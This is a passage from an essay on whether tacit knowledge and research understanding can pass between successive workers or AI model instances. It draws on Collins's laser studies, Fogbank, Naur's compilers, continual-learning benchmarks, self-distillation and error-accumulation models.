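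| When to accept a result | After several matching runs in a morning | After days of tiny adjustments | Partly, by reporting the number of runs |

Most of these lessons fit into a sentence once somebody knows they are worth writing down. Collins calls one common obstacle mismatched salience, in which the expert doesn't realize that the learner needs to hear something and the learner doesn't know to ask. A Russian book had even printed two of the lessons. It mentioned pork fat and included a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, but readers could easily take the drawing as schematic.

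The right amount of grease was harder to specify. One Glasgow researcher judged it by how the thin band that the thread left on the crystal looked, and after a disappointing run he could say only that there probably hadn't been quite enough. But none of the knowledge that passed from Moscow to Glasgow seemed to belong to Collins's most mysterious category, which covers abilities that people may never be able to explain, such as speaking a native language.

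The visits also gave the Glasgow group a reason to continue. After a few days in Moscow they believed the Russian results, although they had not seen a high reading there, and they kept trying through months of failure. Collins suggests that scientists could provide some of this encouragement in writing by reporting how many runs they needed the first time and how many they need now. A complete log would already contain these numbers.

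In one case the written record was more reliable than the expert. The Glasgow group spent three weeks on a piece of sapphire that Checkhov had left with them, tried 20 ways of suspending it, and never measured a Q above about 20 million. When they asked him about it, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece had a lower Q than he had told them.

### Fogbank

Official accounts differ on whether the knowledge of how to make Fogbank, a secret material used in some American nuclear warheads, was lost. The government stopped producing it in the early 1990s and later dismantled the plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) started a program to refurbish the W76 warhead and needed more Fogbank to do so.

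According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the NNSA had kept few records of how a warhead material was made, and almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left. The agency completed its first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. It spent $69 million on the problem: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute and $24 million to keep an assembly plant ready while it waited.

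The NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe for Fogbank. In a list of questions and answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it blamed its problems on the ordinary difficulties of starting a new production line, but admitted that the loss of experienced staff had made the job harder. Los Alamos, one of the agency's own laboratories, was more open about the lost knowledge. It titled its account "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", according to *Curating the Stockpile*, a post by the campaign group NukeWatch.

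The $69 million is not a good estimate of what the missing notes cost, because the old plant was gone as well as the staff, and GAO put much of the blame on management. The new plant opened about a year late, and the program was delayed by almost exactly as long. The agency had also put off work on a substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In a later update, GAO found that other warhead programs still had unrealistic schedules. The agency eventually recovered the process, and it says the new Fogbank is at least as good as the old.

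### Naur's dead programs

Unlike a laser, a computer program is itself a text, so a successor can receive an exact copy of it. In *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued that the successor would still lack the most important part, which he called the program's theory. He used "theory" as the philosopher Gilbert Ryle did, to mean the knowledge that lets people do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

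In Naur's view, a programmer who has the theory of a program can explain which part of the outside world each piece of the program deals with, and why that piece is the way it is. She can also see how best to change the program when someone wants it to do something new, which requires noticing that the new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur thought nobody could reduce such resemblances to rules, any more than they could the likeness between two faces.

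His main example is a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions a computer can run. Group A had written the compiler, and group B wanted to adapt it to a slightly larger programming language. Group B had the annotated code, full documentation, a written discussion of the design, and access to group A for advice. Even so, group B made several major proposals that ignored what the compiler could already do and would have spoiled its structure. Each time, group A saw the problem immediately and suggested a simple solution that fitted the existing design. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without help from group A. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but haphazard additions had made it ineffective.

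Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if people keep using it. He called rebuilding the theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible", and thought a new team would usually do better to throw the code away and start again.

The compiler example supports a somewhat different conclusion, because the documentation discussed at length the facilities that group B overlooked. Group B didn't see that what they had read applied to the change they were making, much as readers of the Russian book could learn about pork fat without realizing how much it mattered. A reviewer who could point to the right passage did help, whereas longer notes probably would not have. Naur doesn't report how long group B had studied the code, so a few more months of study might have made a difference.

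His claim that revival is "strictly impossible" is also narrower than it sounds. He adds that a revival would be costly and might produce a theory different from the original, which implies that a new team could form some theory of the program. A different theory may be good enough for a successor who wants to continue the work.

### Projects that outsiders took over

Open-source software offers a partial test of Naur's claim, because anyone can read the code and the people who wrote it often leave. In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) examined 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. For each project, they estimated the smallest group of developers whose departure would put it in serious trouble, based on who had created and changed most of the files. In 57% of the projects, this group was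 one person.

One of the projects was composer/satis, a tool for distributing software written in PHP. Its two key developers made their last contributions in August and December 2015. By January 2017 someone else had done enough work to count as a key developer, so the project continued after the people who supposedly had its theory were gone. The same thing happened in 128 (41%) of the 315 projects that had lost all their key developers, and usually one new person was enough.

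The researchers also surveyed 33 developers who had taken over projects in this way. The main obstacles they reported were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the official copy of the code. This suggests that they did not find the code almost impossible to understand, but the survey could not include people who had tried, failed and given up.

Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, repeated the study on 36,464 projects, including much smaller ones, and found that only 27% of those that lost their core developers attracted a new one. Part of the difference probably comes from the definitions. Avelino and colleagues counted a developer as gone only if somebody else was still contributing at least a year later, so a project where everyone stopped contributing did not count as abandoned. Many of these projects may have stopped because nobody needed them, so neither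 percentage measures how often an attempted revival succeeds.

These takeovers also didn't test documentation alone. A new key developer might have contributed while the old ones were still active, or asked them questions afterward. She might also have replaced much of the old code with her own, which both studies would count as survival even though it is close to what Naur recommended. The evidence shows that outsiders can continue a program, but not that they recovered its original theory or kept its structure intact.

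### What notes, logs and shared training could preserve

Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). People could write down relational tacit knowledge, but they keep it secret, don't realize that others lack it, or haven't yet noticed that it matters. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge, such as knowing when a driver is likely to let a cyclist through, comes from taking part in a community.

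The boundaries are open to dispute. Taber (2013), reviewing the book, reports that Collins treats the craft knowledge that sometimes stops laboratories from copying each other without exchanging staff as collective. Much of what Checkhov taught the Glasgow group looks relational instead, since Collins was able to write it down. Pinch (2013) questions some of the examples Collins uses and the conclusions he draws from them. The three kinds are still useful for working out which remedies might help:

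| Kind | Better notes | Complete logs | A shared training history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | Yes, if the writer knows what the reader lacks | Often, if the reader can find the relevant detail | Only for what both already knew before the project |
| Somatic | Only as instructions for practice | Partly, if they include video or sensor readings | Yes, for skills that predate the project |
| Collective | Very little | Partly, if they include the community's discussions | Much of it, up to the time of training |

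Better notes would have prevented most of the relational gaps in the laser and sapphire cases, but only after somebody had discovered what to write down. A complete log avoids this problem because it includes details that nobody yet knows are important. If the laser builders had filmed their work, the film would have shown the capacitor close to the electrode. But a viewer would have had no reason to look there until her own laser failed, and searching a long log adds to the time needed to restart work.

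Because instances of a language model share a training history, an instance has the same skills as its successor and can also make a good guess at what the successor will find obvious, which should reduce mismatched salience. But the two may also overlook the same detail, and the Glasgow group learned so much from Checkhov partly because he noticed things they didn't.

Somatic knowledge, or bodily skill, matters little to a model without a body, unless it runs laboratory equipment. The closest equivalent is a skill that the model uses but cannot fully describe. Such skills survive a reset if they came from training, but those picked up during the project are lost unless the model is capable of continual learning.

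A model trained on a field's papers and arguments may have absorbed much of the field's collective taste, including what counts as a convincing proof or a dull question. It can't have absorbed what a particular team came to value after the training ended. Transcripts of the team's discussions would preserve part of this, though people who work together leave a lot unsaid.

### Laboratory skill and theoretical judgment

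Nearly all of this evidence concerns physical devices, industrial materials and software, but Collins believed that even the purest knowledge has a tacit part. He illustrated this with algebra. A teacher can explain in a week how to move terms across an equation, but the pupil also has to know that x means the same in chalk as in print, and that it may mean something else in the next problem. Nobody sets out a complete list of such rules.

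This argument concerns knowledge that all mathematicians share, which a successor with the same education would already have. It does not show that one theorist's sense of a particular problem is equally hard to pass on. Collins chose to study experimenters because their know-how shows in the things they build, and he admitted that he did not know how to study theoretical work in the same way. Earlier surveys had suggested that theorists were not aware of learning much outside formal channels such as journals. He replied that people can depend on a source of knowledge without being aware of it. That is true, but it also means the surveys can't settle whether theorists depend on informal channels.

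Theoretical results can be conveyed well in writing, as Wiles's use of Ribet's theorem shows. Choosing what to try next is a different skill, and Naur's compiler is the closest of these cases to it. Group B had to decide how to extend a complicated structure of symbols that other people had designed, which took no manual skill or special equipment, and they repeatedly chose badly even with the whole design in front of them. Krebs's notebooks suggest that written records were enough for at least part of his project, since a competent stranger could probably have picked several of the next experiments from them. Both cases are weak evidence, because one is a secondhand anecdote and the other is a reconstruction.

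Theorists are also less likely to notice that something is missing from the written record. Researchers who build a faulty copy of a laser find out when they switch it on, and can then call someone who has a working one. A theorist may see no sign of trouble for months, and even then she may blame the difficulty of the problem rather than gaps in the handover.

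## Understanding that takes longer than one episode to acquire

A newcomer with enough time can often work out what her predecessor never wrote down. A theorist who takes over a problem might spend three months rebuilding the intuitions missing from the notes and then make progress. If she and each of her successors had only one day, they would all have to leave before they understood the problem.

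Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this objection in a 2018 written exchange with Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. Christiano hoped to build a trustworthy AI system by combining many copies of a model that imitated short stretches of human work. As Yudkowsky understood the plan, each copy could work for a day at most.

### Agents that live for one day

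Yudkowsky imagined bright agents that each run for one day in total. They start out knowing only arithmetic and can understand algebra by the end of the day. He asked how a system of such agents could ever invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks.

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error. The Hessian is a table of how the error's slope for each weight changes as any other weight changes, so a network with a million weights would need a table with a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimization uses this information to choose better adjustments without writing out the table, because it calculates only the table's effect on one direction of change at a time.

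Yudkowsky picked Hessian-free optimization because it has no everyday equivalent. A teacher can use acceleration to give someone who doesn't know calculus an idea of second derivatives. Yudkowsky knew of no comparable picture that would let such a person use Hessian-free optimization in a design, and he thought they would be very unlikely to come up with one.

Yudkowsky did see one way for the agents to succeed. Any computation consists of tiny steps, so the agents could take turns following written rules and together run a program far more intelligent than any of them. He called this arrangement a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. It would defeat Christiano's purpose, because agents with good intentions can't steer work they don't understand. It is also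 unclear where the rules would come from, since somebody who understood the problem would ordinarily have to write them.

Christiano agreed that well-meaning agents could end up running a harmful process, and said his plan depended on combining them in a way that avoided this. He thought people would eventually converge on good enough answers even if each had only a short time. He thought his main disagreement with Yudkowsky was about how far cognitive work can be broken into parts, and he wanted to settle it by testing simple tasks on which they expected different results. He didn't offer to test Hessian-free optimization itself, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time.

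The agents would also have to succeed without using too much time or labor. Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom an approach like his, so an answer that took a million agents a million days would not have helped him. Ought's relay that autumn was only a partial test, because its players already knew how to program and needed few new concepts.

### How long the concepts take to learn

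Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on algebra or on a day. Let L be the time a new worker needs to acquire the concepts that the next step of a project requires, and let T again be the length of an episode. The argument then has three premises:

1. Acquiring the concepts takes L hours.
2. Notes cannot shorten L.
3. L is longer than T.

If all three are true, no later worker ever understands the problem, however many workers there are. The restart cost r is then at least L, so T − r is never positive.

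The premise about notes is too strong, because learning a concept usually takes much less time than discovering it. Mathematicians spent most of the seventeenth century developing calculus, and students now learn it in about a year. A chain of short-lived workers could therefore reduce L by writing better textbooks. This approach seems to have a limit, since nobody learns calculus in a day even after three centuries of better textbooks.

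The minimum L depends partly on how the concepts are related. Suppose a project has produced five new concepts, each of which takes three hours to learn from the best notes, and that episodes last eight hours. If the concepts are independent, a worker learns the one she needs and has five hours left. If each builds on the one before, learning the fifth takes 15 hours, and every worker runs out of time partway through the third. Dividing the record into modules would not help, because workers can't skip the earlier concepts. L therefore depends on the longest chain of prerequisites rather than on how much there is to learn in total.

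A worker can sometimes use a concept without learning it, as Wiles used Ribet's theorem. This reduces L for everyone who comes later, but somebody first has to understand the concept well enough to prove the theorem. When feedback is quick, sometimes nobody has to understand anything, as with the wheel that people improved by trial and error.

For a language model, the biggest correction is for starting knowledge. Yudkowsky's agents know only arithmetic, whereas a current model has already learned calculus and the published work on Hessian-free optimization in training. Its L covers only what the research program has created since then. For Krebs's project in June 1932, this would have been three chemical reactions, which a trained biochemist could learn in minutes. Wiles's project in 1993 would have taken much longer to learn, though not eight years, since Taylor had learned enough to help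 repair the proof within about 13 months of the discovery of the gap.

For a model, time matters less than whether the material it must read fits in the context window with room left to work, and whether reading it produces the same understanding as having done the work. Dwarkesh Patel and the journalist Timothy B. Lee both doubt that reading can produce that understanding.

### Saxophone lessons and temporary workers

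Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, imagines teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. As soon as the first student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes detailed instructions about what went wrong. The next student reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practiced, and when he fails, the teacher improves the instructions again. Patel says that no child would learn to play this way, but that users have no other way to teach a language model.

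He is surely right about the children, but playing the saxophone is a physical skill, and each child starts as a beginner. Instances of a model are more like a series of equally accomplished saxophonists who each spend one day on a new piece. Each player would save a lot of time by using sheet music marked up by the previous one. But if the piece required a new technique that took weeks of practice, none of them would ever learn to play it.

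Patel's programming example supports the argument less strongly. He found that Claude Code often undid an optimization they had worked hard on together, because the compaction summary left out the reason for it. One more sentence in the summary might have prevented this.

Lee begins *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”* with a kind of tacit knowledge that models already have. He gave ChatGPT five paragraphs of an unpublished essay he wrote in 2012 and asked who the author was. It guessed two other writers. Given four more paragraphs, it confidently named Lee but could not point to anything specific that gave him away. He thinks models acquire most or all of this implicit knowledge in training, whereas people form new hunches every day. His own publishable ideas often begin as hunches, and he suspects that original insights in science do too.

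Lee compares an agent that relies on files to a job filled by a different temporary worker each week. Every worker has the right professional training and spends several hours at the end of the week documenting what happened. He thinks this could work for a receptionist or a pharmacist but would fail in jobs that take more than a week to learn. As an intern at Google in 2010, he needed weeks of reading before he could write the few lines of code that added a column to a database.

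Lee accepts that a model can read in seconds a document that takes a person hours, and that a modern coding agent would not have needed weeks for his database job. He replies that fast reading helps only with what somebody wrote down. If an agent cannot express a hunch, the hunch is lost when the next instance takes over.

But the text that produced the hunch can be saved. A model's internal state depends on its weights and the text in its context window, so a second instance of the model that reads exactly the same text will be in practically the same state. People can't recover a predecessor's hunches this way. A model loses them only if a summary replaces the text or the full text no longer fits in the window.

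It is harder to say whether models form good enough hunches from text in the first place. Lee thinks they are much worse at learning new patterns after training. But a model began to pick up Patel's taste during his essay-writing sessions, which suggests that models keep some of this ability. One test would be to give a model a dozen essays by a writer who began publishing after it was trained, and check whether it recognizes another of that writer's essays as readily as ChatGPT recognized Lee's.

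### Long contexts and good notes

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online essay, defends the opposite view. After finishing a task, a model would write short memories that always stay in its context, such as a company's preferred language, and detailed documentation that it can look up later. The essay assumes a context window of a million tokens, with half needed for the task and half free for memories. Ten tasks a day that each add 1,000 tokens would fill the free half in 50 days, while adding 1,000 tokens a day in total would take 500 days. By then the developer would probably have released a better model, which could inherit the memories and shorten them.

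The essay acknowledges that current models are not very good at writing useful notes for later instances. To do so, a model has to know which of its knowledge came from its weights and which from the session, and guess how a fresh instance will read the notes. The essay proposes training models by scoring how well later instances perform with the notes, but its author had not tested the idea.

This looks plausible for facts about a company but less so for research concepts, because according to the essay, real gains in intelligence would come only from the next generation of models. A commenter suggests publishing a project's documentation where developers will collect it for training, so that the next generation learns the project's concepts too. This would lower L with each new model, but the program would have to wait for the release and give up secrecy.

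Others hope to avoid notes by keeping everything in context. In a later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel considers whether a context window could hold the six months of experience that many employees need to become productive. If a worker read and wrote 20,000 words on each of 125 days, the text would come to 2.5 million words, or more than three million tokens. Patel estimates that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens, so 1,000 working hours would need a billion.

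A model might not be able to learn from a text even if its context window is large enough to hold it. Models get worse with long contexts, and Patel reports that Amodei told him this may happen when developers train a model on short contexts and then have it work with long ones.

### How much models gain from experience

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) measures how much agents learn from a series of related problems. Each series has a hidden pattern that a model can't know from its training. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database that has obscure table names and lists electronics prices in cents but other prices in dollars. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some formats change, so part of what the agent has learned is wrong.

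The researchers ran each system both with its earlier experience and starting fresh on every problem. They measured the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

| What the agent keeps | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole history | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| Notes it writes and updates itself | 18.2% | 7.8% |
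| Automatically extracted memories (Mem0) | Not tested | 20.2% |
| A playbook updated after each problem (ACE) | Not tested | 8.6% |

When working from their own notes, Sonnet 4.6 kept about 72% of the gain it had with the whole history and GPT-5.4 kept about 39%, so the notes evidently lost something useful. Sonnet's notes carried old lessons across a change in conditions relatively well, but the agent then adapted less well to new information. Sonnet also seems to have started from a lower score when using notes, so part of its poor overall result may not have been caused by what the notes left out.

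The best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. No system found the pattern in a series of disease studies, although experts had judged it learnable. Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark, reports that Anthropic's newer model Fable has since outperformed Opus and Sonnet. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which tested eleven model variants with fixed weights, also describes continual learning as a key challenge for current agents.

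Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, ran an experiment closer to research. Five agents designed and tested machine-learning solutions to series of three to five related tasks, with 30 minutes per task. Each agent did every series twice, once keeping its session and files throughout and once starting fresh on every task.

Experience helped the agents mainly early on. A quarter of the way through the time limit, agents with experience led those without it by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale, but by the end the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Sonnet 4.6 finished 7.6 points higher with experience, while the other four agents, including the stronger Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, finished between 0.9 points lower and 0.4 points higher. The agents without experience had evidently learned most of what they needed for themselves within half an hour.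 When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol 15, 30 or 60 minutes per task in one series, experience improved its search and final results less the more time it had.

They also tested whether written lessons could replace the full session. Agents started each task fresh but received cards that recorded earlier claims, the evidence for them, and the conditions in which they might fail. As a control, some runs used cards from an unrelated series. Relevant cards improved the first solutions of three of the four agents by 2.6 to 5.9 points, but those three did worse on a measure of how soon they found good solutions. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, unrelated cards improved the final result about as much as relevant ones. Judging from the logs, good information may not have helped more partly because very specific cards kept Sonnet using a weaker type of model.

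Most of these comparisons rest on one pair of runs, so the small differences mean little. More importantly, the tasks do not test Yudkowsky's argument, because an agent that started fresh could learn what it needed well before time ran out. L was therefore shorter than the episode. To test the argument, researchers would need a problem whose concepts take a model more than one full context window to learn, even with good notes.

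### Moving experience into the weights

In both benchmarks, the agents' experience stayed in context or in files. A model can't simply go on adding to its context, because of how much memory it takes up. For every token it reads, it stores a set of numbers that it consults when processing later tokens. Patel's figures are for Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, which stores 320 KB per token of context. Its weights hold far less for each token that it saw in training:

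(70 billion weights × 16 bits) / 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits per token

The context uses 320 KB, or about 2.6 million bits, per token, which is about 35 million times as much as the weights use. At this rate, a million tokens would need about 330 GB, more than twice the 140 GB needed for all the weights. Newer designs need less storage per token.

The ratio compares storage, not understanding. The model calculates those 2.6 million bits from the text and its weights, so they add no new facts. Patel thinks the compression in the weights is an advantage, because people learn by condensing experience into intuitions rather than by keeping every observation available.

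Updating weights has its own problem, catastrophic forgetting. A network stores its knowledge across many shared weights, so training it on something new can overwrite what it already knew. The magazine Transformer contrasts this with the brain, where the hippocampus quickly stores new memories in largely separate groups of neurons while the neocortex changes slowly. Google's Nested Learning similarly combines parts of a network that change quickly with parts that change slowly. The computer scientist Bing Liu told the magazine that Nested Learning probably just makes a model forget a little less.

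Weight updates also need a lot of data. Patel's example of a successful system that learns in use is Cursor's code-completion model, which learns from more than 400 million requests a day, all with the same objective. A single research project produces far less data of this kind.

Researchers hope to get more out of limited experience with on-policy self-distillation. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model can sometimes judge an answer better than it can produce one, especially if it has extra information. Suppose an agent has spent a week on a chemical reaction and learned that moisture ruins it. The method could then work like this:

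1. The software makes two copies of the model. The teacher has the week's record in its context, and the student doesn't.
2. The student writes a plan for the next batch.
3. The teacher reads the student's plan and, at each word, assigns a probability to every possible next word. Where the student wrote "fill the flask", the teacher might strongly prefer "dry".
4. The software adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
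5. The process repeats with other tasks until the student tends to plan for dry flasks without seeing the record.

"On-policy" means that the student learns from its own attempts. At each word, training reduces the quantity

Σ q(a) · ln[q(a)/p(a)]

where q(a) is the teacher's probability for a possible next word a, p(a) is the student's, and the sum covers every possible word. If the teacher gives "dry" 0.8 and "fill" 0.2 while the student gives each 0.5, the total is about 0.19. It falls to about 0.03 if the student moves to 0.7 and 0.3, and to zero if they agree. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses a version that caps each word's term at 0.05, which limits how much any single word can contribute.

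According to Patel, the method needs no outside score and gives feedback on every word, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning may give a single reward for the whole attempt. It also doesn't teach the student to recite the week's transcript. But once the student makes an error, everything it writes afterward follows from that error, so the teacher's later feedback helps little. Patel suggests having the teacher rewrite the attempt from the error onward.

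Distillation could make Yudkowsky's condition irrelevant, because later workers would start with what earlier ones had learned. In the example of five concepts that build on one another, the first eight-hour worker could learn two. If training then added those two to the model's weights, the next worker could learn two more. After another round of training, the third could learn the last one and have five hours left for the problem. This assumes that the teacher understood the concepts and that the student kept them while learning others.

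The assumption that the model keeps its existing abilities is uncertain. In *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Davion and Rui (2026) studied how far the method moves a model from its original behavior, since larger changes can cause forgetting. They varied the type of material the teacher saw (a demonstration, feedback or a rephrased version) and its source. The range of movement was 5.1 times as wide across types as across sources when measured per token (a word or part of a word), and 2.2 times as wide over whole answers. Developers would therefore need to choose the type of material carefully, though a short demonstration is very different from months of research.

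Other recent experiments changed a model's weights without this method. Inc. Russia reports that Georgia Tech researchers invented news events for 2030 to 2035 and trained models on articles and questions about them. With their system, Synapse, a version of Llama 3.1 answered 73.67% of questions about the events correctly, compared with 63.32% for one of the best alternatives. The advantage was largest when a question required connecting several events. But the models were sometimes worse at recalling exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and looking these up in a database worked better.

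The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports on a November preprint in which a model edited some of its own 27 billion weights, and the best edit raised its score on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started again from the original weights, so the experiment did not show that improvements could accumulate, and nobody had yet replicated it. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas had predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution to continual learning, but these experiments fall well short of one.

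Patel also suggests a more speculative approach he calls dreaming, in which a model builds simulations of its work and practices in them. The model EfficientZero would probably beat a human novice at an unfamiliar Atari game if each had two hours with the game, because it plays dozens of imagined games for every step of the real one. An unsolved research problem is harder to rehearse, because a simulation of a chemical reaction, for example, is only as good as the current understanding of that reaction.

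Even successful training would not completely replace notes. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, an online essay, argues that repeated retraining improves a model's general picture of the world but does not give it information about the current state of affairs. Similarly, a chemist with 20 years of experience still has to read the label to know what is in a flask.

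## Errors and weak hints across many episodes

A chain of workers may have every skill and concept a project needs and still fail because one worker passes on a mistake. The next worker has only the record, so if a wrong result looks right, everyone afterward builds on it. Another problem is that workers pass on too few of their slight observations.

### How undetected errors add up

Suppose a project takes 250 day-long episodes, about one working year, and each episode has a 2% chance of leaving an error that nobody notices. Each episode is then sound with probability 0.98. If the errors are independent, so that a mistake in one episode makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all 250 are sound is

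0.98²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0064

or about 0.6%. An average project contains five errors.

Now suppose someone checks each day's work before the next episode begins, catches 95% of the errors, and has them fixed. An error gets through with probability 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, so the chance that every episode is sound becomes

(1 − 0.001)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

A check that catches 99% of errors would raise this to 95%.

Both results depend heavily on independence between episodes. Suppose half of all projects are so easy that nothing goes wrong, while each episode in the other half has a 4% chance of error. The average error rate per episode is still 2%, but about half of the projects now finish without an error.

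The check's misses may not be independent either. If two checks each caught 95% of errors and their misses were independent, together they would catch 99.75%, leaving a 98.8% chance of a sound project. But if the second checker is another instance of the same model, it may miss exactly the errors the first one missed and add nothing.

"Sound" is also a strict standard, since a mistake in a side result may do no harm. But the one wrong line that survived Ought's 41-player relay could have made the final answer wrong by itself.

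### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

The 2% is an illustration, but people have tried to estimate how failures accumulate in real agents. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple model. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. If h is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

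S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

This works like radioactive decay, with h as the half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through each day's work has a 25% chance of getting through two days' work. The 250-episode calculation has the same form, and its 2% error rate corresponds to a half-life of about 34 episodes.

If an agent fails at a constant rate, its 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, of its 50% horizon. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 15 minutes and its 50% horizon at 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He thought the fit suggested that tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant rate would predict 0.4% success on 12-hour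 tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time.

 Ord's own prediction for 12 hours was 6.25%, but that halves the success rate too few times.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Another researcher had fitted the same data with one more parameter, k:

S(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant. If k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, and if k is above 1, it rises. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. A lower k means more failures on short tasks and fewer on long ones:

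| | Task one-eighth of the 50% horizon | Task eight times the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 (constant rate) | 92% | 0.4% |
| k = 0.6 (AI agents) | 82% | 9% |
| k = 0.37 (people) | 73% | 22% |

If agents do become less likely to fail as they continue, splitting their work would do harm, because each fresh agent would start again at the high initial failure rate. *On economics of A(S)I agents*, an online essay, draws this conclusion. With k at 0.6, one agent has a 9% chance of completing a task eight times its horizon, while eight agents that each do an eighth of it have a 0.4% chance (0.5⁸) of all succeeding. With k at 1.5, the single agent's chance would be less than one in a million, and the eight agents' chance would still be 0.4%.

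So it matters a lot which side of 1 the true k is on, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that we can't tell which from a horizon curve. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance for each hour of a hard one, and half the tasks are of each kind. It completes 50% of one-hour tasks and (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 41% of two-hour tasks. The second hour looks much safer than the first, although neither failure rate has changed, because the two-hour successes are nearly all easy tasks. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

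Zhao solves this by running each task more than once. In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. That is twice as long if k is 1, but only about 1.4 times as long if k is 2, so comparing how the two chances fall as tasks get longer gives an estimate of k.

In METR's data, Zhao found no model whose 95% interval clearly indicated a falling failure rate. In an older release of the data, the intervals for the five strongest models indicated a rising rate. In the newer release, so did the intervals for three of the five strong models that Zhao could test in the same way. When Zhao used only tasks whose lengths came from timing people, none of the ten strong models had an interval that indicated a rising rate.

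This is a single-author preprint, and its results depend on assumptions that can't be verified from the data. METR's data include each task at only one length, so a k above 1 might just mean that longer tasks are disproportionately hard for agents. The argument against splitting therefore loses its main support, but Zhao's results don't show that splitting helps.

Some separate evidence suggests that a fresh start can help. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that models make more mistakes when their context contains their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, although letting a model think before answering reduced it. A fresh start would remove the old mistakes from the context, provided the notes didn't repeat them.

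### A million steps without an error

Small improvements in reliability make a large difference over a long chain of steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 693. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) completed far more steps by dividing the work as finely as possible and having models vote on every step.

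Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. Reasoning models working alone had done well with up to five or six disks (six take 63 moves) but failed almost completely with more. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves.

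A separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, handled each move:

1. The model received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
2. It replied with the next move and the position that would result.
3. The software collected replies until one answer had three more votes than any other.
4. It passed the winning position to the next call.

Suppose a reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case. If an answer needs a lead of k votes (a different k from the one in the failure curves), the right answer wins with probability

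pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p at 0.999 and a lead of three, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, and the chance of solving the whole puzzle is 99.9%, compared with about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶ without voting. If p were only 0.99, a lead of three would give a 34% chance of solving it, and a lead of four would give 99%. Longer tasks therefore need few extra votes per move. In the actual run, the system made every move correctly.

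The votes have to fail independently, and Meyerson and colleagues tried to make this more likely by discarding any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens instead of repairing it. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding these replies also reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

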